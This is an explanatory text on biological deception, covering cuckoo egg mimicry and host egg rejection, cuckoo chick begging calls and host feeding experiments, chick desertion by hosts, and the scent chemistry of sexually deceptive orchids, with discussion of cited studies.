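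Related hosts in the same grassland use different cues. Red-faced cisticolas rejected 33 of 59 foreign eggs, and seemed to respond to colour only when the contrast of the markings also differed. Rattling cisticolas rejected 23 of 37, based on colour and marking size. So no single feature seems to be the best cue for every host. Across the three species, the measured features explained between 26 and 44 per cent of the variation in rejection. Hosts may also check features that nobody measured, or reject eggs more readily after seeing a parasite near the nest.

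Other hosts, like the thrushes that reject browner eggs but not bluer ones, reject only some kinds of mismatched egg. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, tested grey bushchats in Yunnan, China, where they are the most common local host of the common cuckoo. The bushchats rejected 93.3 per cent of white eggs from the white-rumped munia, but only 5.6 per cent of blue model eggs.

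### Varied eggs or strict checking

A host can spot foreign eggs more easily by noticing smaller differences or by laying eggs unlike those of its neighbours. Spottiswoode and Stevens compared these defences by measuring the distance between eggs across ten measures of colour, luminance and pattern. The table gives the average distance between the eggs of different host females, the distance that three-quarters of rejected eggs exceeded, and the average distance between host eggs and those of the cuckoo finches that specialize on that host.

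| Host | Distance between females' eggs | Smallest distance that usually led to rejection | Distance from cuckoo finch eggs | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | Not parasitized locally | – |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 52% |

Prinias have the most varied eggs and are the least precise at telling foreign eggs from their own, while red-faced cisticolas have the least varied eggs and are the most precise. Both are predicted to reject about half of their cuckoo finch eggs. Cuckoo finches that parasitise red-faced cisticolas lay closer copies of their host's eggs, as expected if rejection drives mimicry. Spottiswoode and Stevens suggest that the rattling cisticola, which is intermediate in both egg variation and discrimination, is a former host whose defences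 ended parasitism by the cuckoo finch locally.

The test eggs came from each host's own species, so prinias received more varied eggs, and that alone could raise their measure of discrimination. Spottiswoode and Stevens argue that they avoided this problem by giving every host difficult choices. But in all three species the measure is between 72 and 81 per cent of the distance between females' eggs, much as it would be if it simply reflected the range of eggs tested. The predicted rejection rates do not depend on this measure, though the rate for red-faced cisticolas is based on only seven cuckoo finch eggs.

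Eggs can vary through different combinations of features, even when the range of colours and markings is narrow. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* compares 25 species of African warblers and weavers. The eggs of parasitized species did not vary significantly more in individual features than those of other species, but the features occurred in less predictable combinations. Red-faced cisticolas, for example, all lay turquoise eggs with blotches or fine spots. The individual features of their eggs vary less than those of any other warbler in the comparison, but they occur in enough different combinations to help a female tell her eggs from another's.

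This is only a correlation, and some of the species without parasites may have had them in the past. Introduced birds provide evidence closer to an experiment. Village weavers taken to places without the diederik cuckoo, their usual parasite, evolved less varied eggs, and Spottiswoode and Stevens note that this change should protect the eggs from the sun. Egg signatures therefore seem to have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits when there are no parasites to detect.

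Signatures may work best when they fall into separate categories. In the 2026 experiments by Dixit and colleagues, zitting cisticolas rejected nearly every foreign egg of a different category from their own but accepted 35 of the 38 in the same category. Overall they accepted 40 per cent of foreign eggs, compared with about half in three other hosts, and made the fewest mistakes with their own eggs. The 40 per cent is probably higher than the rate for random eggs, because 42 per cent of the test eggs happened to match the host's category. Only about one in six random eggs would match, and the same responses would then give an acceptance rate of about 17 per cent.

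### How parasites inherit their eggs

Cuckoo finches lay varied eggs, as their hosts do, but the way they inherit egg colour limits what they can copy. In *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race*, Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues (2022) obtained DNA from 196 cuckoo finches in 141 nests. The finches from prinia nests and those from cisticola nests belonged to separate maternal lines that split about 2.3 million years ago. Smaller branches within these lines corresponded to particular host species and types of egg. Among the finches that use prinias, for example, one branch lays blue to white eggs and another lays red to white ones.

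The rest of the genome had no such divisions, so cuckoo finches must mate freely with birds raised by other hosts. The genes for egg colour are therefore almost certainly on the W chromosome, which only female birds carry and which they pass to their daughters largely unchanged.

Inheritance through the mother keeps each line's mimicry intact, but it also prevents the blue and red lines from combining their genes. Some prinias lay olive-green eggs, which need both the blue and the red pigment, and these eggs have recently become more common in the study area. No known cuckoo finch lays them. Egg colour in prinias was not linked to the maternal line, which suggests that prinias inherit it from both parents and can produce new mixtures. In chickens, crosses between breeds with blue and red eggs can produce olive-green ones. However, Spottiswoode and colleagues did not identify the cuckoo finch's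 colour genes. Even without this constraint, cuckoo finches might take a while to copy a host egg type that has only recently become common.

Common cuckoos follow the same rule only in part. *Cuckoos* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence, describes an analysis of about 300 of their genomes. The eggs' background colour passed almost exclusively from mother to daughter, but their markings depended more on genes from both parents. The older idea that only the mother influences her daughters' eggs therefore holds much better for colour than for pattern. The researchers also found that a gene possibly involved in egg colour had moved to the W chromosome from another chromosome. Maternal lines can apparently acquire new genetic material this way, though presumably not often.

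### Whether cuckoos choose matching nests

A cuckoo could overcome the variety among host eggs by laying only in nests where her own eggs matched. Antonov and colleagues looked for this in north-western Bulgaria among marsh warblers, whose eggs vary a good deal between females. They compared each of 22 cuckoo eggs with a host egg from the same nest and with one from the nearest unparasitized nest, on average 61 metres away. The two nests in each pair had similar laying dates and were similarly close to trees, from which cuckoos watch for hosts.

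The cuckoo eggs differed from the hosts' background colour by an average of 3.3 JND in the nests where the cuckoos had laid them and 3.1 JND in the neighbouring nests. The match was slightly closer in the parasitised nests for the colour of the markings (5.0 JND against 6.0) and for luminance (2.9 against 4.6). None of these differences was statistically significant. However, the measurements varied so much that the study could easily have missed an average advantage of one JND in background colour, so a weak preference for nests with matching eggs is still possible.

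Two earlier studies, of reed warblers and great reed warblers, had found that cuckoo eggs matched host eggs better in some aspects of colour in the nests cuckoos had chosen than in other nests. Antonov and colleagues point out that neither study checked whether the other nests were equally available to cuckoos. They also doubt that cuckoos could choose nests by egg match when host eggs vary continuously, because a female would need to know what her own egg looked like and remember how well it matched the eggs in several nests.

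Cuckoo finches choose the right host species. Spottiswoode and colleagues found eggs that mimicked the wrong species in only 1.8 per cent of 276 parasitized nests, although hosts may have removed others before anyone saw them. Within a host species, however, the females apparently lay haphazardly rather than choosing the right individual, so the limit that random laying places on success seems to apply in practice, at least to this parasite.

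### How close a copy can usefully get

A parasite that lays at random can hardly do better than to lay an egg that passes for a real host egg, so the acceptance rate of host eggs in other females' nests shows how much a better copy could achieve. Lund and colleagues predicted that drongos would accept about 10 of 114 random drongo eggs, or 9 per cent. A perfect mimic would have the same success if drongos had about 11 equally common signatures. The prediction for cuckoo eggs was 6 per cent, but with only 28 cuckoo eggs the difference could easily be due to chance. African cuckoos therefore have little to gain from laying eggs that are more like drongo eggs in general, because even a real drongo egg would be rejected in most other females' nests.

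Parasitic eggs thus match host eggs most closely in the features that hosts check, and variation among hosts sets a limit beyond which closer copying brings little benefit. Cuckoo finches may not have reached this limit with prinias. In the painting experiment, prinias rejected 27 of 44 real cuckoo finch eggs (61 per cent), even though the researchers had matched them closely for colour to the human eye. In the earlier trials, prinias had rejected 50 per cent of the prinia eggs. The difference could be due to chance, but Dixit and colleagues suspect that prinias use some feature that nobody has measured. If so, cuckoo finch eggs should evolve to resemble prinia eggs more closely in that feature while still lacking scribbles.

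## Feeding experiments with cuckoo chicks

Many reed warblers reject an egg that looks wrong, yet feed a cuckoo chick until it is several times their own weight. Biologists used to explain this by calling the chick a supernormal stimulus, with a huge red mouth and constant begging that no parent could resist. If they were right, selection on cuckoos has produced something much like the giant painted eggs of the gull experiments, and the two kinds of exploit are more alike than they seem.

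Whether a cuckoo chick is a supernormal stimulus depends on what we compare it with. We can compare a giant egg with a normal egg, but a cuckoo chick has thrown out the rest of the brood, so we could compare it with one warbler chick or with four. If the hosts bring it more food than they would bring one warbler chick but no more than they would bring four, it is supernormal only in comparison with the single chick.

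### One chick that sounds like four

In 1998 the zoologists Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble published a test of why reed warblers bring so much food to a single cuckoo chick. They replaced warbler broods with single blackbird or song thrush chicks that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers accepted these chicks but brought them much less food than they bring a cuckoo chick, about as much as they bring one of their own. A cuckoo chick's large size therefore does not by itself explain how much food it gets.

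The obvious difference between the cuckoo and the other chicks was in their calls. A single cuckoo call is much like a single warbler chick's, but the cuckoo repeats it about 5.6 times a second. A whole brood of warblers makes about 3.6 calls a second, and a blackbird or thrush chick about one. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside a lone blackbird or thrush chick, the adult warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect. The researchers also played calls beside ordinary warbler broods. The calls of one extra warbler chick made no difference, but those of a cuckoo or a brood increased feeding, so the noise of a loudspeaker alone could not explain the result.

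The chick in the nest stayed the same while the sound changed, so this design can show that the calls cause the extra feeding. But both recordings increased feeding, so the results don't show whether the cuckoo is copying the calls of a brood or exaggerating those of a single chick.

### Making up for a single mouth

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo*, found that warbler parents combine the open mouths (gapes) they see with the calls they hear, which together indicate hunger more accurately than either does alone. A cuckoo chick has only one gape to show, but it gets a brood's share of food by calling fast enough to compensate.

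The toy calculation below illustrates the trade-off. It uses the call rates given above, but the gape areas and the rule that parents add the two columns are invented.

| In the nest | Gape area (one warbler chick = 1) | Calls per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four warbler chicks | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Cuckoo | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Cuckoo calling at a brood's rate | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Blackbird | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
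| Blackbird with cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker | 2 | 6.6 | 8.6 |

A cuckoo that copied a brood's calling rate would get about a quarter less food than the brood. To get the same amount, it has to make two more calls a second than the brood, one for each unit of gape it lacks. But simply adding gape and calling rate doesn't fully predict feeding. A lone warbler chick, which calls about 0.3 times a second, would score 1.3, less than half the blackbird's total, yet real warblers fed the two about equally.

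Kilner and her co-authors conclude that the cuckoo chick succeeds by matching its begging to the way its hosts respond, not by mimicking a brood's display. The chick exaggerates one component of its begging, but the hosts' overall response is ordinary.

Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, tested other reasons for the rapid calling. Cuckoo chicks' begging rose and fell with hunger and served only to get food, not to stop hosts from rejecting them. A cuckoo grows about as fast as four warbler chicks together and more slowly than a blackbird chick, so the rapid calling isn't explained by a need for more food than a brood. The results were mixed on whether a cuckoo is greedier than a host chick because it has no siblings to starve. Cuckoos demanded more than host broods did relative to one measure of need, but not relative to another.

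Warblers can work harder for a while if someone adds chicks to their nest, but *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* suggests that a cuckoo would gain little by begging for more than it does, because it would then depend on a feeding rate that warblers have not evolved to sustain. Sounding like several chicks also works better than sounding like one very hungry chick. Extra food benefits a single chick less and less, so parents have not evolved to keep increasing their deliveries to it, while four chicks can use far more.

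A warbler chick could in principle also get its parents to bring more food by calling faster. But in a brood of four, it would share the extra food with its siblings while making the extra effort alone. A cuckoo chick gets all the extra food because it has no siblings in the nest.

### Do cuckoos get more than a brood?

Sources disagree about whether hosts feed a cuckoo chick more than a brood of their own. Van Oosten (2023), in *Food Provisioning and Body Mass of Nestling Meadow Pipits and Cuckoos*, summarizes earlier work on reed warblers and a few other hosts as showing that they feed a cuckoo no more often than their own brood. But Rivers (2010) lists a 2001 study by Tomáš Grim and Marcel Honza among those in which a parasite's begging raised feeding above the level for a host brood. Grim and Honza also studied reed warblers, in the Czech Republic, and their results are consistent with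 a supernormal effect.

Part of the disagreement may come from which host brood the cuckoo is compared with. Warblers at the Czech site raise 3.2 chicks on average. A cuckoo that received as much care as a brood of four would get 25 per cent more than the average brood there, so the same behaviour would look supernormal when compared with the average. A cuckoo also stays in the nest for about 18 days, while warbler chicks leave after 11 or 12, so in its last week there is no host brood of the same age to compare it with.

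Comparing feeding rates at parasitized and ordinary nests shows how much care a cuckoo chick gets. To find out which of the chick's features is responsible for that care, researchers have to change one feature at a time.

### The red mouth

Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus) is not a supernormal stimulus*, tested the cuckoo chick's red mouth, which had seemed its most obviously exaggerated feature. They reddened the mouths of some host chicks and left their nestmates as controls. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers fed the reddened chicks no more than the others. Parents might still bring more food overall to a nest full of red mouths, so the team also reddened the mouths of whole reed warbler broods, and again feeding did not change.

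These experiments are better tests of redness as people see it than of a cuckoo's mouth as a bird sees it. In *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) object that such experiments ignored bird vision. They measured the chicks of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, and of its host, the red-flanked bluetail. The hawk-cuckoo chick has a patch of bare skin on each wing that is the same colour as its gape, and earlier experiments had shown that the patch induces hosts to bring food. The patch seems to serve as an extra mouth, so the hawk-cuckoo uses a visual signal to make up for having only one gape, while the common cuckoo uses sound.

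Tanaka and colleagues calculated that the parasite's signals, especially the wing patch, stand out more to a bird than the host chick's do. The signals differ in hue mainly because the parasite's reflect more ultraviolet. Being easier to see could help in a dark nest, but a model of the eye can only show that a signal is more visible. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that whether parents respond more strongly to the exaggerated colours still has to be tested. A positive result in bluetails would not overturn the negative one in robins, dunnocks and reed warblers.

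### Competition in cowbird nests

Cowbird chicks usually grow up among host chicks, so they may get more food because they are better at reaching it rather than because they are more attractive to the parents. Dearborn (1998) studied brown-headed cowbirds in indigo bunting nests and found no support for the idea that begging behaviours peculiar to cowbirds help them get food. For instance, cowbirds sometimes flutter their wings while begging, but the buntings appeared to ignore it.

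Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002), in *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds*, attribute much of the cowbirds' success to size and an early start. An adult cowbird weighs about three times as much as a bunting, and its chick tends to hatch first and can double its weight in a day. Cowbirds in bunting nests grew just as well with host chicks as without them, but markedly worse beside another cowbird. But shiny cowbirds, a related South American species, fare poorly in the nests of rufous-bellied thrushes, whose chicks are larger. An irresistible signal should work there too, so this pattern favours competition as the explanation. In 1998, Lichtenstein and Spencer Sealy had reached the same conclusion about cowbirds in yellow warbler nests.

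Competition among the chicks explains how they divide the food but not how much the parents bring. Small hosts feed parasitized broods at a much higher rate than broods of only their own chicks. The cowbird's louder begging could cause this, and so could the extra time host chicks spend begging when a cowbird is in the nest.

Rivers removed competition from nestmates by leaving one cowbird or red-winged blackbird chick alone in each nest of Bell's vireo, a small American songbird. The vireos did not respond to these chicks as they did to their own young, and the foreign chicks did poorly as a result. A single cowbird was not an adequate stimulus, let alone a supernormal one, probably because its begging did not match what vireos respond to.

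### Cuckoo calls played to other species

If a begging call exploits a general bias in songbirds, it should also work on species that played no part in its evolution. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites several tests of this prediction and adds one on barn swallows.

| Parents | Relation to the parasite | Calls played | Feeding |
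|---|---|---|---|
| Reed warblers | Regular host | Common cuckoo | Rose |
| Red-winged blackbirds | Live outside the cuckoo's range | Common cuckoo | Rose more than with cowbird calls |
| House wrens | Host | Shiny cowbird | Rose |
| Great tits | Not a host | Shiny cowbird | Rose |
| Barn swallows | Rare host | Common cuckoo | Fell |

The blackbirds and tits resemble the butterflies that chased orange car indicators. Nothing about them shaped the calls, but the calls worked anyway.

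The swallows are the exception. Tian's team worked in north-eastern China, where the cuckoo's main host is the oriental reed warbler. They placed a loudspeaker near swallow nests and counted feeding visits for an hour at a time, with the speaker either silent or playing the calls of swallow or cuckoo chicks. Males fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or swallow calls. Females did so only when the recorded cuckoo chicks came from reed warbler nests.

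The silent hour always came first, so disturbance might explain some of the drop in feeding from that hour, but not the difference between cuckoo and swallow calls, which the team played in random order. More seriously, the swallow calls did not reliably increase feeding either. When the researchers analysed the years separately, the calls made no significant difference. If parents do not bring more food when they hear extra chicks of their own species, their failure to respond to cuckoo calls is weak evidence about cuckoos in particular. The recordings of a cuckoo from a swallow nest also all came from one chick, which the team had recorded on a phone. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to assume that other small birds respond to the same stimuli as reed warblers.

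### Calls tuned to the host

Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the begging calls of cuckoo chicks in the nests of reed warblers, great reed warblers, dunnocks and meadow pipits with those of the hosts' own chicks. The structure of the notes differed between host species but was the same in all the cuckoos, so the cuckoos were not copying individual notes. But cuckoos in dunnock nests called faster than cuckoos in reed warbler nests, although they grew at the same speed, and dunnock chicks also call much faster than reed warbler chicks.

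Cuckoos in great reed warbler nests are harder to interpret. When young, they called more slowly than cuckoos in reed warbler nests, but after eight days they called faster. They could have been tuning their calls to the host, but they also grew faster, so they may have been demanding more from a larger host. Butchart and colleagues note that nobody knew how the other hosts combine sight and sound, whereas the argument for reed warblers was convincing because this was known.

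A comparison like this can't show whether cuckoos inherit their calling rates or acquire them. Inheritance through the mother's W chromosome works for egg colour but would not be enough for calls, because male chicks also need food and have no W chromosome. In 2006 Joah Madden and Davies reported an experiment in which they moved cuckoos between hosts. They found that the difference in calls between cuckoos from reed warbler and dunnock nests developed through experience and increased the amount of food that hosts brought.

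*Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that newly hatched chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, call like the chicks of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. If researchers move a cuckoo chick to the nest of a buff-rumped thornbill, the length and pitch range of its calls change over the following days until they closely resemble a young thornbill's. The chick first produces a variety of notes, then keeps those that bring food.

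Like selection on eggs, this is a search guided by the host's response, but it happens within one chick's life. Unlike an egg, a chick can adjust to whichever host it gets, so an exploit can fit its victim closely without generations of selection against that victim in particular.

### Why hosts that reject eggs accept chicks

Davies (2011), in *Cuckoo adaptations*, distinguishes trickery, which gets eggs and chicks past a host's defences, from tuning, which gets them good care once the host has accepted them. Egg mimicry is trickery, whereas the common cuckoo chick's begging calls in a reed warbler's nest are mostly tuning, since the warblers will feed almost any chick, however odd. In terms of Holen and colleagues' model, the warblers do not reject chicks for begging too hard, so the risk of rejection does little to limit exaggeration.

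This leaves unexplained why a bird that examines eggs so critically does not examine chicks. The biologist Arnon Lotem proposed in 1993 that learning to recognize chicks would do hosts of the common cuckoo more harm than good. In a simple version of his argument, let P be the chance that a nest is parasitized, and s the share of a brood that a host saves by rejecting the parasite, for instance by nesting again. A host that accepts everything raises an average of 1 − P broods per attempt.

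Now take a host that learns what its chicks look like from its first brood. With probability 1 − P it learns correctly, and after that it averages (1 − P) + P × s. With probability P, the only chick it sees is a cuckoo. It will then reject its own chicks for the rest of its life and raise none. Its average in later broods is

(1 − P) × (1 − P + P × s),

which is higher than 1 − P only if s is greater than 1. Rejecting a cuckoo would have to save more than an entire brood, so learning does worse at any rate of parasitism.

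Learning to recognize eggs differs from learning to recognize chicks because a parasitized clutch still contains most of the host's own eggs. A host whose first clutch is parasitized learns to accept both kinds, which leaves it no worse off than a host that accepts everything. Hosts that learn eggs average (1 − P) × (1 + P × s) broods, where P is the fraction of nests parasitized and s is the fraction of a brood saved by each rejection. Ignoring mistaken rejections, this is always higher than the 1 − P averaged by hosts that accept everything. If a fifth of nests are parasitized and each rejection saves half a brood, accepting everything yields 0.80 broods, learning chicks 0.72 and learning eggs 0.88.

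The argument may apply less widely than textbooks suggest. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, points out that it covers only learned recognition. A host that recognised its chicks innately could not make this mistake. In many species, first-time breeders reject foreign eggs, which suggests that they do not need to have seen a brood first.

Grim's preferred explanation is that hosts that remove parasitic eggs seldom meet a parasitic chick. If cuckoos lay in 20 per cent of nests and hosts remove 80 per cent of their eggs, only 4 per cent of nests contain a cuckoo chick, and selection for rejecting chicks is a fifth as strong as it would be without egg removal. Rejecting a chick also benefits the host less than rejecting an egg, because the host has already spent time incubating it and, with the common cuckoo, has already lost its own brood. On this view, chick rejection should evolve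 mainly in hosts that cannot keep parasitic eggs out, and the known cases fit fairly well.

### Desertion without recognition

Reed warblers at the Czech site desert about 15 per cent of cuckoo chicks before the chicks can leave the nest. In *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, Grim (2006) tested whether the parents desert because they are exhausted, because the nest holds only one chick, or because they have been caring for it for a certain time.

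To separate these possibilities, Grim swapped warbler broods that differed in age by four or five days on average, so some parents cared for chicks longer than usual and others for less time. He did this with broods of four and with single chicks. If exhaustion caused desertion, parents should desert only the broods of four, because a single chick needs less than half the food of a normal brood even when it stays too long. If parents deserted chicks for being alone, they should desert single chicks however long they stayed. Instead, desertion depended on the length of care. The evidence rests on few desertions, because Grim stopped enlarging the samples after six to limit the chicks' suffering.

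A host that follows this rule does not need to know what a cuckoo or its own young look like, so a better disguise would not help the parasite, which would instead have to grow up faster. That is presumably hard for a chick that must become several times heavier than its hosts, and Grim thinks cuckoos are unlikely to evolve an effective counter-adaptation.

### Hosts that reject chicks, and chicks that match

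Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos easily evade the egg defences of the superb fairy-wren, a situation in which Grim would expect the host to reject chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young*, found that fairy-wrens abandoned 40 per cent of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. They abandoned every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which parasitises them only occasionally, but never deserted broods of their own.

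According to the University of Cambridge, the female fairy-wren stops feeding the cuckoo chick and starts a new nest while it starves. One cue is that the chick is alone, since fairy-wrens usually raise three or four, and another is a begging call that sounds wrong. Females also get better at rejecting cuckoos with experience of raising their own young. Lotem's argument rules out this kind of learning, but a lone chick is a warning sign whatever it looks like, which may protect a first-time mother from learning to recognise a cuckoo as her own. Fairy-wrens sometimes abandon a chick of their own, however, if it is the only one to hatch.

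In *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens*, Langmore (2010) concludes that the cuckoo's resemblance to fairy-wren chicks evolved in response to this rejection. The gap between 40 and 100 per cent supports that conclusion, because the regular parasite does better than the occasional one. But a comparison of two cuckoo species alone cannot rule out that some other difference between them explains the gap.

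Gerygones, small warblers that also live in Australia, go further. In studies that Grim reviewed in 2011, researchers filmed them picking up live little bronze-cuckoo chicks and throwing them out of the nest. One team saw this happen soon after hatching, before the cuckoo could destroy the brood, so the hosts saved nearly all of it. Another found that gerygones sometimes threw out their own chicks by mistake, so they face the same trade-off as hosts that reject eggs.

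In New Caledonia, the shining bronze-cuckoo's host has bright and dark chicks. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* predicted a matching cuckoo chick for each form but reports only a bright one, whose features, particularly its white down, improve its match with both. The cuckoo chick seems to be a compromise between the two host forms, as the multiple-models explanation of imperfect mimicry predicts.

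Resemblance in calls is more common than these few cases suggest. *Coevolution of acoustical communication between obligate avian brood parasites and their hosts* counts 31 parasitic species whose chicks reportedly mimic host begging calls and 6 with supernormal begging. The total for all chick adaptations is also 31 species, so the six must also be classed as mimics.

Most of these reports lack careful measurements. Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2026) checked one of the oldest in *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*. Levaillant's cuckoo grows up alongside the chicks of babblers, group-living birds that feed the young cuckoo for weeks after it leaves the nest. The researchers measured 2,552 sounds and used a statistical method to assign each cuckoo call to the host it most resembled.

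Brown babblers are the cuckoos' main host in West Africa. When cuckoos raised by them called between meals, the method assigned the calls to brown babblers 91 per cent of the time. The calls they made while being fed were closer to those of another babbler species, and cuckoos raised by other hosts showed little specific resemblance to them. These figures are less certain than they look, because many calls came from the same birds but were treated as independent. If the pattern holds, selection has matched to the host's calls the call that a young cuckoo uses while it follows the group, when babblers mostly ignore it and occasionally attack it. Redondo and colleagues suggest that sounding like a babbler helps the cuckoo to be tolerated.

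## Chemical and field tests of deceptive orchids

Several hundred species of orchid exploit an insect's search for a mate, much as cuckoos exploit a bird's care for its young. Biologists call this sexual deception. The flowers imitate females, usually of bees or wasps, and deceived males carry pollen from one flower to the next. Males find the flowers mainly by scent, which chemists can copy compound by compound. This lets them test which parts of the imitation matter in finer detail than ornithologists can by painting eggs.

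### Identifying the active compounds

Experiments with hidden flowers first suggested that deceptive orchids attract insects by scent. Almost a century ago, the naturalist Edith Coleman found that Australian wasps could locate orchids they could not see. Vereecken and colleagues (2011) describe European experiments in which male insects kept approaching flowers wrapped in mesh or velvet that let the scent through. But a flower can give off hundreds of compounds, and an insect may ignore most of them.

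To find which compounds attract the males, chemists soak the flower's lip, the enlarged petal on which the male lands, in a solvent, and do the same with females of the pollinating species. They inject each extract into a gas chromatograph, a long heated tube from which different compounds emerge at different times. Half of the stream goes to an ordinary detector, and the other half passes over an antenna cut from a male and held between two electrodes. A change in voltage shows that the antenna has detected a compound. A mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and weighs the fragments, helps identify it. The chemists then synthesize the compound, put it on a dummy in the field and count the males that respond.

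Field tests are essential because an insect can detect a compound without being attracted to it. In *Identification of (Z)-8-Heptadecene and n-Pentadecane as Electrophysiologically Active Compounds in Ophrys insectifera*, Bohman, Weinstein and colleagues (2020) found two compounds that the fly orchid shares with females of a wasp that pollinates it. One stimulated male antennae in six of ten recordings and the other in two. But the wasps were too scarce for field tests, so the researchers could not test whether either compound attracts males.

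### Common compounds in an unusual blend

In 1999 Florian Schiestl and his colleagues published the first full identification of this kind for an *Ophrys* orchid, the early spider orchid (*Ophrys sphegodes*), which is pollinated by the solitary bee *Andrena nigroaenea*. Male antennae responded to 14 compounds that the flower shared with female bees, according to Bohman's team, or 16, according to the review *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*. The main ones were alkanes, which are plain chains of carbon and hydrogen, and alkenes, which are similar chains with a double bond between two carbon atoms.

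The review cites this overlap as evidence against an older idea that *Ophrys* flowers produce only "second-class" attractants, weaker than those of real females. But shared compounds aren't conclusive, because the flower might mix them in the wrong proportions. In a follow-up published in 2000, Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues put synthetic blends on dummies. Alkenes led to significantly more approaches and pounces, while alkanes alone were no more attractive than an odourless dummy, but the two together worked best. Alkanes therefore had an effect only when alkenes were present, whereas the features of a herring gull's egg seemed to contribute separately to its appeal.

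The orchid's leaves contained mostly the same compounds in different proportions. Plants use these compounds in the wax that keeps their surfaces from drying out, so orchids could make them long before any orchid deceived a bee. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found alkenes in the flowers of 18 of 20 orchid species from ten genera, most of which attract pollinators in other ways. Each lip carried about 240 to 2,540 nanograms of alkenes in four species that rely mainly on male bees, and less than 30 nanograms in those that rely mainly on female bees.

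Larger lips do not explain this contrast. The lowest amount of alkenes per square millimetre among the species that rely on male bees is more than three times the highest among those that rely on females. But the four species that rely on males may have inherited their high alkene levels from a common ancestor, so they may not be independent cases. Two of them belong to a genus whose flowers male bees sleep in, which suggests that large amounts of alkenes can attract males even when the flower does not fully imitate a female.

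Some Australian orchids rely on a much rarer substance. *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* imitates the wingless females of the wasp *Neozeleboria cryptoides*. In 2003 Schiestl, Rod Peakall and their colleagues reported that the flower and the female share a single attractant, now called chiloglottone, and that it is enough on its own to make males try to mate with a dummy, such as a black bead four millimetres across. Bohman and colleagues list other unusual attractants from Australian orchids, including pyrazines in the hammer orchids.

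An orchid that uses common wax compounds must get their proportions right to attract one species of bee and not another. Chiloglottone is itself distinctive, so a flower that uses it has fewer features to match. However, the chiloglottone signal may be harder to evolve. A flower with a roughly bee-like blend of alkenes could attract an occasional male, and selection could then improve the blend, but selection has no such starting point in a flower that makes no chiloglottone.

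### What the flowers match and what they leave out

Males of the large Australian wasp *Lissopimpla excelsa* are the only pollinators of the five Australian *Cryptostylis* orchids, and some ejaculate on the flowers. Chemists had already found an acid in one of these orchids that made males approach a dummy, though hardly any landed. In *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025) looked for what makes the males try to mate.

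The team cut flowers into four parts and found that the middle and tip of the lip attracted the most males. These parts contained two unusual alkenes. The team put synthetic versions on red 3D-printed plastic flowers and watched for three minutes at a time. The alkenes worked together with the acid, but only in amounts that seemed unnaturally large. Phillips and colleagues therefore suspected that the alkenes were pro-pheromones, which become attractive only after air breaks them down. Breaking these alkenes at their double bonds would produce three aldehydes, so the team tested those too.

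| Scent on the plastic flower | Trials | Approached only | Landed | Of these, tried to mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid alone | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Alkenes alone | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Aldehydes alone | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Acid and alkenes | 19 | 23 | 14 | 2 |
| Acid and aldehydes | 12 | 19 | 27 | 8 |

The last two rows come from the same two days, so they are directly comparable. The aldehydes attracted roughly three times as many landings per trial as the alkenes, although the dose was about a thousand times smaller. The share of landed males that tried to mate was also higher with the aldehydes (8 of 27, against 2 of 14), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

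There is good evidence that the aldehydes are potent, but only indirect evidence for pro-pheromone mimicry. The flowers contained small amounts of one aldehyde and traces of another, but the team could not detect the third. The flowers might also make the aldehydes themselves. Phillips and colleagues suggest coating flowers with antioxidants, which should make them less attractive if the air produces the active compounds.

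If the hypothesis is right, simply comparing extracts would be misleading, because the most abundant compounds would not be the ones that males respond to. The flower and the female wasp also differ in one of their two alkenes, which is abundant in the flower but present only in traces in the wasp. Both contain plenty of the other. This difference might hardly matter to a male, because the two alkenes release an aldehyde in common when they break down.

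Visual resemblance seems to matter less than scent, and its role is easy to misjudge. In one experiment, males of the long-horned bee that pollinates *Ophrys heldreichii* responded to the flower's pink outer petals, which look nothing like a bee, rather than to the bright, intricate lip pattern that people had taken for an imitation of the female. Researchers offered the males this flower and one from a related species without a conspicuous pattern, both in clear boxes that kept the scent in. The males preferred the patterned species, but they chose at random when the researchers replaced the pink outer petals of both flowers with identical pink card. In another species, *Ophrys arachnitiformis*, neither the colour nor the presence of the outer petals affected how attractive the flower was to its own pollinator.

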